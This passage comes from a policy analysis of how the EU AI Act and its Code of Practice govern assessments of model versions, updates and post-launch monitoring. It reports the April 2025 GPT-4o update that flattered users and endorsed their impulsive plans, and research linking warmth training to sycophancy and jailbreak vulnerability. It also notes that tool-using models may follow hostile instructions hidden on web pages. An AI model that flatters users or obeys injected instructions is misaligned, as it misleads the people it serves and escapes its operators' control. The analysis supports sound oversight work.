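The broad meaning prevents a signatory from assessing only the less risky version it sells to the public. If M's reasoning version is the most advanced, M's risk assessment must cover that version, including a form without safeguards. The narrow meaning lets the signatory compare M 1.1 with the original M, even though they are legally the same model. Without the narrow meaning, the Code's rules for similarly safe or safer models could not apply between versions of one model.

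Signatories also tell the AI Office about successors in advance. A Model Report describes the versions on sale, in use or about to go on sale, and how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also outline how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities. M's report in March should give some warning of a reasoning version already planned for September. This outline is high-level and the plans may change, so it cannot replace test results.

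A model is first placed on the market only once, so one that crosses the threshold after launch never has to undergo a pre-launch evaluation under Article 55. Suppose a company launches a model after 8×10^24 FLOP of training and adds 3×10^24 a year later. The total of 1.1×10^25 makes it a systemic-risk model. The company might dispute that total, because recital 111 refers to computation that enhances the model "prior to deployment". On the Commission's reading, however, the company's duty to evaluate the model begins when the total crosses the threshold.

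The one-model rule also appears to extend the transition period for older models to their later versions. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and in paragraph 109 the European Commission applies that deadline to them "throughout their entire lifecycle". If a company launched a model in June 2025 and released a far stronger version from the same run in late 2026, the new version would apparently keep the 2027 deadline. Under the April draft, a modification that used more than about 3×10^24 FLOP would have counted as a distinct model and would probably have lost that deadline.

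### GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5

Whether GPT-6.2 is legally a version of GPT-6, and whether Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are legally versions of Fable 5, depends on the pre-training runs behind them. Their version numbers suggest that they are, but companies choose these numbers for their customers.

Anthropic has disclosed enough to show that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are versions of one model under both the guidelines and the Code's glossary. Its system card for the 5.1 models, dated 1 September 2026, describes them as two configurations of a single model with identical weights and different safeguards. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in much the same way.

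The relationship between 5 and 5.1 is less certain. Anthropic calls 5.1 "a new large language model", but developers use that phrase loosely and it has no legal effect. The training data is better evidence. Fable 5 was trained on data up to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, while 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic must have trained 5.1 on newer material, but the system card is dated only 92 days after 1 June, and M's pre-training alone takes 90 days. Anthropic therefore probably added the newest text late in training. It could have done this near the end of a new pre-training run or while training the old base further, and the legal answer is different in each case.

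Cutoff dates are a poor guide to whether models share a pre-training run. Anthropic gives the same cutoff, January 2026, for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The three models could share a run, but they could equally come from separate runs on data that Anthropic collected up to the same month.

Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 upgrades and says they produce text up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models. A new base with fewer parameters could explain the speed, but so could quantisation or better software for running the same base. If 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all came from one pre-training run, Anthropic placed one model on the EU market in 2026. If each had its own run, Anthropic placed three models on the market in about five months, and the recital's deadline applied to each.

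OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, to changes in the composition of its pre-training data. This is the clearest public evidence for OpenAI's models, and it suggests that the two did not share all of their pre-training. It does not show whether GPT-6.2 came from the same run as GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 could be a version of GPT-6 or a new model.

The AI Office should be able to tell whether a successor from a signatory such as Anthropic or OpenAI is built on the same pre-training run. A Model Report must describe a model's training method and data and how they differ from those of the signatory's other models, and a new systemic-risk model also requires a new notification. Outside researchers and customers don't have access to these documents. A developer could inform them with one sentence in a system card stating which pre-training run the model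 came from.

### Small changes with large effects

Critics object that computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that some institutions quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by fine-tuning them. The datasets were not particularly large, and the fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original computation.

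The post is about the threshold for outsiders, but the objection is also relevant to in-house work. If a small amount of training can add a dangerous ability, treating the result as the same model might mean relying on an old evaluation that misses an important change.

For in-house changes, the Commission has a good reply that a provider can't escape its duties by calling a product a new version, because it must assess the model continuously, however much the model has changed. A threshold for significant change would arguably be worse, since a provider could stay just below it. Under the Commission's approach, someone always has the duty to assess the model, but the provider may still not test at the right time. A small change can easily fall short of the next compute-based trigger for testing, so the provider also needs triggers based on what the model can do.

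The reply doesn't hold for outsiders. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model with one-hundredth of the original compute will not normally become a provider, even if the model gains a dangerous ability. The European Commission could still act, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on that answer would have a strong complaint if the Commission later fined it for a smaller modification.

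Responsibility then stays with the original provider, who must anticipate what others may do. Signatories test whether their safeguards withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The Commission considers only very large modifications too unpredictable for the original provider, which implies that the provider can foresee smaller ones. The blog's examples cast doubt on this. If a small dataset can change a model's abilities in ways its developer did not expect, an evaluation before release may miss the risk.

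## A released model is changed

M's provider will keep adjusting the model after its launch in March 2027. The provider may retrain M to sound friendlier, connect it to the web, let it work longer on each answer or sell a cheaper version. Most of these products would legally still be the same model, so recital 114 sets no new deadline. Signatories of the Code have a separate commitment, which depends on whether a change undermines their last assessment.

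### When a change requires a new full assessment

Every Model Report contains a justification for considering the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories must update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Measure 1.2 also requires them to conduct a new full assessment in the same circumstances.

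Suppose M's provider justified the launch by showing that M could find simple flaws in software but could not break into a realistic network without an expert's help. That argument would still hold after an update that improved M's translations, but it would lose its main premise after one that taught M to plan attacks, even if M's scores on every other test stayed the same.

The Code gives five examples of grounds for an update. Serious incidents and better testing methods can arise without any change to the model. The other three examples cover changes:

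- The model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies, such as deceiving users) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A condition that the signatory itself listed in the Model Report has occurred.

The last example limits the provider's freedom to decide later what matters. If M's provider wrote in March that its justification assumed M could not run code, adding code execution would meet the listed condition. A vague list leaves more room for argument, so the AI Office has a reason to examine the list at launch.

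It is less clear whether every material gain in ability counts. Read literally, the first example would require a full assessment of M's biological and cyber risks because its translations had improved. But signatories agree in the Code's recitals to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. That favours a narrower reading, under which the change must affect the justification. METR uses the wider rule in its template for companies, which calls for a full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances change materially. A company that adopted this rule would do more testing but have fewer arguments about which changes matter.

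None of these grounds depends on retraining. A provider can give customers a very different product without changing the model's weights, by changing its tools or its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation).

### Before release, or within a reasonable time

The deadline depends on what caused the update. If a deliberate change to the model triggers it and the signatory makes that change available on the market, the signatory must complete the full assessment and the updated report before the release. If something else triggers the update, the signatory "should" finish within a reasonable time after becoming aware of it. The Code does not specify a number of days, but it treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, so one or two months would be easier to defend than six.

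The distinction reflects what the provider controls. The provider can postpone its own upgrade, but it may learn only afterwards that a hospital chain has built M into a system that recommends treatments.

Adding tools is clearly a change to the model, because it creates a new version under the Code. Raising a limit on inference compute is harder to classify, but the deadline before release should apply. A provider could call it a change to the service, since the weights and tools stay the same. However, Measure 7.6 lists more inference compute as a way in which a model's capabilities change, and the provider chooses when to raise the limit.

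The provider has a better argument for delaying an update if it sells an unchanged M to a new industry, such as electricity companies. That is a change of use, so the wording allows a reasonable time for the update even if the provider planned the sale for months. But the Code also covers uses that "will change", so the provider has grounds for an update once it expects the sale. To keep selling M, it must also judge the model's risks acceptable, which makes a long delay hard to justify.

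Safety fixes can usually go out immediately. If M's provider blocks a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards, the fix supports the justification, so it does not trigger the test. If it did, the provider would have to leave the flaw open for weeks while it assessed the fix.

Once a signatory has confirmed an updated report by completing its internal approvals, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. Suppose M's provider plans to release new tools on Monday 7 June 2027 and allows 20 business days for evaluation. Ignoring public holidays, testing must begin by Monday 10 May and end on Friday 4 June. If the provider confirms the report that Friday, the AI Office must have access to it by Friday 11 June, four days after customers receive the tools, whereas the report for the original launch was normally due by the launch date.

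The provider might be able to delay the report further, possibly to 2 July, because the Code's extension of up to 15 business days covers updates on the same conditions as first reports. But the extension is meant to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model", and M has been on the market since March, so the AI Office could question whether it applies.

### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, because a company that has fully assessed a powerful model would learn little from repeating all the work on a weaker version. The signatory compares the model with a safe reference model separately for each systemic risk, so a version could qualify for biological risk but not for cyber risk.

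M can serve as the reference if:

- it has completed the full assessment, with acceptable risks, and the AI Office has received its Model Report;
- the signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for a company's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

The other version must then meet three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the version could cause harm.
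2. The version scores no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

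The signatory must add a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the version qualifies, the signatory need not arrange outside evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the version's Model Report. If the version qualifies for every risk, the six-month reporting rule also does not apply.

The signatory must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain in the Model Report why the version qualifies. If the product is legally a new model, it still needs a full assessment before launch, but that assessment need not include the outside evaluations. If it is another version of M and meets the conditions for every risk, M's justification normally still holds, so Measure 7.6 does not require a new full assessment.

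In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of SaferAI, gives an example using Anthropic's product names. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, most of its effort will go into Opus. Opus can only be the reference model once the AI Office has received its Model Report. If all three launch on the same day, a company that used the 15-day extension for Opus would therefore probably have to wait before relying on it for the others.

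A reference can also lose its status. Suppose researchers show on 1 September 2027 that M gives far more help with dangerous pathogens than its tests suggested. The provider then has until 1 March 2028 to find another reference for its cheaper version, or to complete everything it skipped. This six-month grace period covers only the reduced duties. The cheaper version may have the same flaw, so the discovery could also trigger Measure 7.6 for it directly, and the provider may not keep selling it if the risks are unacceptable.

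The Code also says that any model placed on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference, even without a full assessment. The AI Office could still object if there were other reasons to doubt that model's safety. This rule now matters mainly for small models, since a new frontier model is unlikely to score as low as one from early 2025.

### Four changes to M

Suppose M went on sale in March without tools, and its provider now considers four changes.

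| Change | New full assessment before release? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A friendlier tone | Not automatically | Whether light tests find a material change in behaviour or safeguards |
| Web access and code execution | Yes | The launch assessment did not cover M with these tools |
| Ten times the inference compute | Yes, unless the launch tests used a similar amount | How much compute the evaluators gave M |
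| A cheaper version that scores no higher than M | No, if it meets the other two conditions | Whether its safeguards still work and whether its price makes new misuse practical |

**Tone.** A small change to M's style can also affect its reliability. Ibrahim (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to respond more warmly and then tested their reliability. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports that the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' incorrect beliefs. If M originally reinforced such beliefs 10% of the time, the same increase would raise that to 14%. The effect was strongest when users expressed sadness. Models that the researchers fine-tuned to be colder were at least as reliable as the originals, so fine-tuning alone does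 not explain the decline.

Not every update that makes a model friendlier needs a full assessment. Reinforcing false beliefs is a systemic risk only if the harm is serious and widespread enough, for example to public mental health, which the Code lists among the areas to consider. M's provider should begin with lighter-touch evaluations that include emotional conversations and false claims by users. If the results cast doubt on the provider's justification, it must complete a full assessment before release.

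The provider should also retest M's safeguards. The Oxford researchers found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can refuse a plain harmful request and still comply with a jailbreak. If M's justification depends on its refusals, the provider needs to test M with both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks.

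These tests would still be needed if a new system prompt replaced the fine-tuning. In the Oxford experiments, system prompts that asked for warmth had similar but smaller and less consistent effects, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

**Tools.** Web access and code execution change what M can do, even if its knowledge stays the same. M can suggest an attack on a hospital network without them, but a person has to try it. With these tools, M can look up the hospital's software, run the attack, read the error message and try again. It may also follow hostile instructions hidden on a web page. These are new routes to harm, so the provider needs to do a full assessment before releasing M with the tools.

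The light test of M's coding tool in January covered only an internal job, so it cannot replace tests of what the public might do. If the provider had already planned the public tools in March, it should have included them in the launch assessment, because the Code requires evaluators to match the model's expected use. It could then reuse those results.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest higher risk. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Their example includes HonestCyberEval, a test that shows the model which section of code contains a planted flaw. Because the model gets this help, failing is good evidence of low risk, but passing is only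 weak evidence of danger. A model like M would probably pass, so its provider should move on to a more realistic test, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

**Inference compute.** A provider can spend more compute on an answer by letting M make more attempts or reason for longer. If M succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

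1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose M writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 5% of attempts. In ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An attacker can check which exploit works, so one success is enough.

Longer reasoning might let M solve problems that it would otherwise fail however often it tried. M's provider might reply that users could already ask the same question ten times, but that is true only of repeated attempts, which the launch assessment should have allowed for. If the evaluators gave M a similar amount of compute in February, their results already cover the change. If they tested it only at the old limit, the justification no longer applies to the changed model, and the provider needs a new full assessment before raising the limit.

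The cheaper version meets the second condition for a similarly safe model because it scores no higher than M on the relevant benchmarks. The provider must also check that compression has not weakened the safeguards and that the low price does not make new kinds of misuse practical. At a tenth of the price, a criminal could buy ten attempts for the cost of one. The Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk, so this could matter for large-scale fraud or hacking. If the provider finds no material increase in any systemic risk, it can release the version without a new full assessment.

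### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an update changing a released model's behaviour predates the Code. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

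OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

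OpenAI had tested the update before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to launch based on the other results, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

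If the Code had applied, the update would have been a deliberate change to a model already on sale to the public, so any full assessment would have been due before release, but it is much less certain that one would have been necessary. OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update, and a signatory with that expectation would probably have concluded that its justification still held. The AI Office could have cited the expert testers' doubts as reasonable grounds for a closer look, but their impression that the model was "slightly off" is weak evidence of a systemic risk.

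The small group of users in the trial received the new version through a commercial service, so a similar trial in the EU would probably make the change available on the market. A signatory that needs a full assessment should therefore finish it before the trial, although the trial may reveal problems that earlier tests missed. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed with signatories in July 2026 using real-world information in this way to complement testing before deployment.

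### Who decides what is material

The provider is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't, because a full assessment takes weeks. If the provider decides no assessment is necessary, it also sends no updated report, so the AI Office may not know there was a decision to question.

However, "reasonable grounds" is an objective standard, so a provider cannot meet it merely by sincerely believing that its update is harmless. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and provide evidence of them if the AI Office asks. The AI Office could ask why the provider released M's friendlier version without a full assessment, but it would first need to notice the change.

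The Code does not define "materially". A fixed threshold would be hard to write because the same gain can matter for one model and not for another, but published examples would help. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* web page, the experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office for continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

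Small changes can also add up. Suppose M solved 50% of the tasks in a cyber test at launch, and its provider's justification is valid for scores up to 60%. Four updates then add three percentage points each. Each update looks minor compared with the previous version, but the fourth brings M's score to 62%. The provider would notice this only if it compared each update with the version it fully assessed in March.

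The Code supports that comparison because the justification comes from the latest Model Report and the full assessment behind it, so a series of small updates doesn't reset the starting point. Signatories' safety margins must also allow for improvements after the assessment, and each update uses up some of that allowance.

The rules for similarly safe models are less clear on this point. A signatory might compare M 1.1 with M, then M 1.2 with M 1.1, and so on. A version that skipped the full assessment cannot be a reference. But a new model that used the lighter route has completed an assessment of a kind, and the Code does not specify whether that qualifies it to be the next reference. Requiring each reference model to have completed an assessment without reductions would be safer, since errors could otherwise accumulate from one comparison to the next.

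Benchmarks can miss a change. The warm models in the Oxford study were less reliable in conversation than the originals but did almost as well on two standard benchmarks. Mougan and colleagues warn that a test gives little information once models score close to the maximum. If M and an upgraded version both score 99%, one could still be more dangerous than the other.

Comparing individual answers may be a better method. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a report on measuring how modifications change a model's behaviour, considers both this and comparing overall capability profiles. If two versions of M each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but each gets 100 right that the other gets wrong, their scores are identical even though 200 answers have changed between right and wrong. The provider would have a reason to examine those 200 questions,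 particularly if many concerned the same risk. Even this method would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy unless the questions had given the model an opportunity to flatter someone.

### What signatories promise about updates

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely.

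OpenAI's public framework under the Code is less definite. Under it, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including after deployment. Like xAI, OpenAI treats an update only as a possible trigger for testing, so it commits to less than Google DeepMind does.

Other public promises focus on new models. OpenAI promises to publish its findings on severe risks with each "frontier model release", which does not necessarily include every update to an existing model. Anthropic promises to test new models thoroughly before releasing them. By signing the Code, both companies also accepted its test for material changes, so these narrower promises do not exempt them from it.

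Anthropic also regularly updates its classifiers, the filters that detect prohibited uses, based on how people use its models. These updates can be material too. Anthropic can normally deploy a stricter filter immediately, but a looser one might remove a safeguard on which the model's justification depends. Anthropic would then have to complete a full assessment before relaxing the filter, even though the model had not changed.

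## A released model stays on sale

M's provider may not change the model for months after launching it in March 2027. During that time, no new release will trigger testing, but customers will find new uses for M, criminals will look for ways to misuse it, and researchers will develop better tests. For signatories of the Code, continuous assessment at this stage means monitoring M constantly and repeating the full assessment when new evidence or a fixed date requires it.

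### Monitoring after launch

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to monitor a model from the day they place it on the market. They look mainly for signs that its risks may no longer be acceptable and for reasons to update the Model Report. They must also use their best efforts to gather information for the Framework's forecast of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has reached.

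The Code lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all use. Some rely on people coming forward, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). Signatories can also analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy, or search known malware, software repositories and public forums for traces of the model.

The best way to monitor a model depends on how the company supplies it. M runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can notice that one account has sent thousands of requests about hospital software, and can read M's hidden chain of thought, the reasoning that M writes before it answers. A company that publishes its model's weights sees none of this when people run the model on their own computers, so it must rely more on forums, malware samples and outside research. Signatories that build their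 own products on a model must monitor it there too, so M's provider has to monitor M in its chatbot as well as its API.

Monitoring cannot replace testing. Logs show what people have done with M, which may be much less than M can do.

### Free access for outside evaluators

Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the model after launch. The Code doesn't specify how many. For each systemic risk, the evaluators get the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The last may be a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

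Access to the least restricted version is especially useful after launch. If users find a way around M's safeguards, they have something close to that version, and evaluators who have already tested it can estimate how much harm the flaw might cause. Signatories must publish suitable criteria for choosing evaluators. They may set stricter criteria and security measures for access to the least restricted version because it is the riskiest to share.

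Measure 3.5's duty after launch is stricter in one respect than the duty before launch. A signatory can launch without outside tests if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators, but Measure 3.5 exempts only similarly safe or safer models.

Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Evaluators lose their protection against retaliation if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, use their findings as a threat or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may delay publication until at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. If a university team reports a flaw in M on Monday 5 April 2027, the company can normally delay publication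 only until 17 May (ignoring public holidays).

The evaluators' publications are valuable because signatories have to publish little. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code for requiring public summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports only under limited conditions. An outside report also makes it hard for a provider to deny that it knew about a problem. If the flaw undermines M's justification, the provider has a "reasonable" time to update the Model Report, starting when it learns of the flaw in April.

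### The six-month report

Measure 7.6 also requires a signatory to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among the signatory's most capable models on the market. The comparison is with the signatory's own models, so a company's best systemic-risk model qualifies even if competitors sell stronger ones. More than one model can qualify, but the Code doesn't specify how close to the best one in capability a model must be.

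The updated report must use the results of a new full assessment, which includes deciding again whether the risks are acceptable. Once a year, the minimum in xAI's public framework, would therefore not be often enough for a leading model that keeps changing.

The signatory doesn't have to send the six-month update if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
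- the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

The first exception applies only if these characteristics have not changed at all, whereas the ordinary trigger for an update refers to *material* changes. On a literal reading, even a friendlier tone could rule out the exception. The six-month report is therefore a useful check on the combined effect of small updates. A provider could argue that changes that don't affect systemic risk shouldn't count, which is reasonable for one trivial update but less so for a long series of them.

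The second exception exists so that providers don't have to assess a model just before a stronger one replaces it at the top of their range. A stronger version of M would not literally qualify, since M can be placed on the market only once. This makes little difference, because such a version would normally need its own full assessment and an updated report before release.

Under the first exception, a model that stays exactly the same might never have another scheduled assessment. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that continuous assessment "may involve" thorough measures "at regular intervals", and it does not exclude unchanged models. Signatories to the Code can rely on its exception, but a non-signatory that adopted the same rule would have to persuade the Commission that the rule was adequate.

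### When an unchanged model needs new tests

A provider can discover that a model is more capable than it thought, without anyone having changed the model. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 briefing from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example based on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 80% reliability. On a set of narrow cyber tasks, one recent frontier model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, its time horizon was about four hours.

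Tasks that take people longer generally require more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A low score may mean that the model ran out of tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Small token budgets used to be a reasonable choice, because many older models lost track of long tasks and gained little from more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that this began to change with models from November 2025, which could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

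AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it over a risk threshold. It also found that each doubling of the number of tokens adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. If a provider had set its threshold at 20%, the model would pass it at about 14 million tokens. A criminal could easily afford that, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

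The effect of a larger compute budget depends on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published budgets with much larger ones for six released models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The larger budgets raised average scores by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. They raised scores by only about 0.3 and 1.3 points on two software engineering tests, and by about 0.3 points on a medical test. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it is based on only 12 problems.

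The cyber results are more worrying for a provider. All ten models the study covers on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even these tests did not reach the models' limits. The testers did help the models by telling them whether each attempt had succeeded. That is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit works, but less so in fields where answers are hard to check.

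Better test methods are one of the Code's grounds for updating a Model Report, but only if they materially undermine the provider's justification. A provider could argue that its safety margin already allowed for incomplete elicitation, but it would probably need to rerun some tests to find out whether the margin was wide enough. It would also struggle to claim that it hadn't heard of the problem after MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covered the AISI briefing on 3 July.

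The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation and these findings predate M's launch, so M's provider should use large budgets from the start. If, after March 2027, researchers find another way to get more out of existing models, the provider may have to reassess M.

New measurements can also lower an estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of long tasks in its test suite from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the estimates changed somewhat. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced recent models' time horizons at 50% reliability by up to 20%. A lower estimate does not undermine a provider's justification, but these corrections are a reason to check a surprising result before relying on it.

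Serious incidents and near misses can also prompt a new assessment of an unchanged model. In a near miss, a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can count even if it involves a similar model from another company, so M's provider also needs to follow what happens to its competitors' models.

### The yearly Framework assessment

Signatories must also review their own methods. Under Measure 1.3, they assess their Framework every 12 months from the date they place the model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or their adherence to it, or will do so. The Code gives three examples:

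- The company will change how it develops models, in a way that could make the risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks of one of its models are unacceptable.
- The risks of one of its models have changed materially or are likely to, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective.

In the first part of the assessment, the signatory considers whether its methods suit its current models and its plans for the next 12 months. In the second, it records any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them, and plans how to prevent more. The assessment doesn't necessarily involve testing M again, but it may affect later tests, for example if the signatory finds that its trigger points missed an important update.

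The review is also a good time to examine "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

If the Framework needs changes, the signatory must make them without undue delay and give the AI Office the new version. The Code doesn't expressly require the signatory to send the assessment.

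### M's calendar after launch

In the simplest case, M's provider delivers its Model Report on launch day and then makes only minor updates, none of which needs a full assessment. The table compares this case with two others. In one, the provider plans to launch a stronger model on 15 September 2027. In the other, a near miss occurs on 10 May.

| Duty | Minor updates only | Stronger model due 15 September | Near miss on 10 May |
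|---|---|---|---|
| Next updated report on M | 1 September 2027 | None scheduled | About 2 July 2027 |
| Following six-month date | 1 March 2028 | None if M is no longer among the most capable | About 2 January 2028 |
| Framework assessment | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 | Promptly if the near miss calls the Framework into question, otherwise 1 March 2028 |

In the simplest case, a provider delivering the report on 1 September would have to test for 20 business days, from 4 to 31 August. Starting in July would be wiser, to leave time for analysis and any new safeguards.

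The planned launch on 15 September removes the September deadline for M, but the new model needs its own full assessment before that date. If the launch is delayed until October or later, the exception no longer applies and M's report is due. The Code provides no extra time, so a careful provider would keep the tests of M ready. If the launch goes ahead, M will probably drop out of the group of most capable models, even if most customers still use it.

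In the third case, a hospital's security team finds attack code that criminals wrote with M and stops it before it runs. Whether M needs a full assessment depends on how skilled the criminals were. If M's justification rested mainly on the claim that only experts could use it for such an attack, and the logs show that these users were beginners, that claim no longer holds. The provider might spend a week investigating, test M from 17 May to 11 June, confirm the updated report on 25 June and give the AI Office access by 2 July. In the meantime, it may keep selling M only if it judges the risks acceptable, so it might have to restrict access or withdraw the model.

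The near miss might also require an early Framework assessment. The Code's 12 months run from the date the model was placed on the market, so it is unclear whether an assessment in June would move the next one to June 2028. Keeping the March date would be safer.

### Is six months too slow?

AI companies now release models much more often than every six months. Among the models McFadyen and colleagues studied, which may not include every release, Anthropic's came out two to three months apart, in November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. OpenAI's came out one to two months apart, in December, February and March. Judging by its announcements and system cards, Anthropic's later launches, from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, were about six to ten weeks apart.

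Capabilities are also growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. At the faster rate, the best models' horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between reports six months apart. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget.

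A model's capabilities can change in as little as a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month after Claude Mythos Preview first launched, a newer version solved a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

However, most of this growth comes from new models and versions, which have their own assessment deadlines, and it doesn't make an unchanged M more capable. On this view, the six-month report only has to catch what the other triggers miss, since those triggers apply throughout the six months. A provider that learns of a serious problem in April, for example, cannot wait until September to deal with it.

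That is a good reply, but the other triggers work only if the provider notices a problem and accepts that it is material, while a fixed date applies regardless. Halving the interval would strengthen this safeguard but add considerable work. If each assessment took 20 business days of testing, M's evaluators would spend almost a third of every quarter repeating it.

The exceptions seem a more serious weakness than the interval. Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, so its first six-month report would normally be due on 9 December. If Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are new models, Fable 5 is probably no longer among Anthropic's most capable. If they are versions of the same model and 5.2 required an updated report, the six months started again in November. In either case, Anthropic would probably not have to report on 9 December. Frequent releases lead to many new assessments, but an older model can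 remain widely used without a scheduled assessment of its own. Signatories could reduce this problem by setting time-based trigger points for every model they still sell.

### When the duty ends

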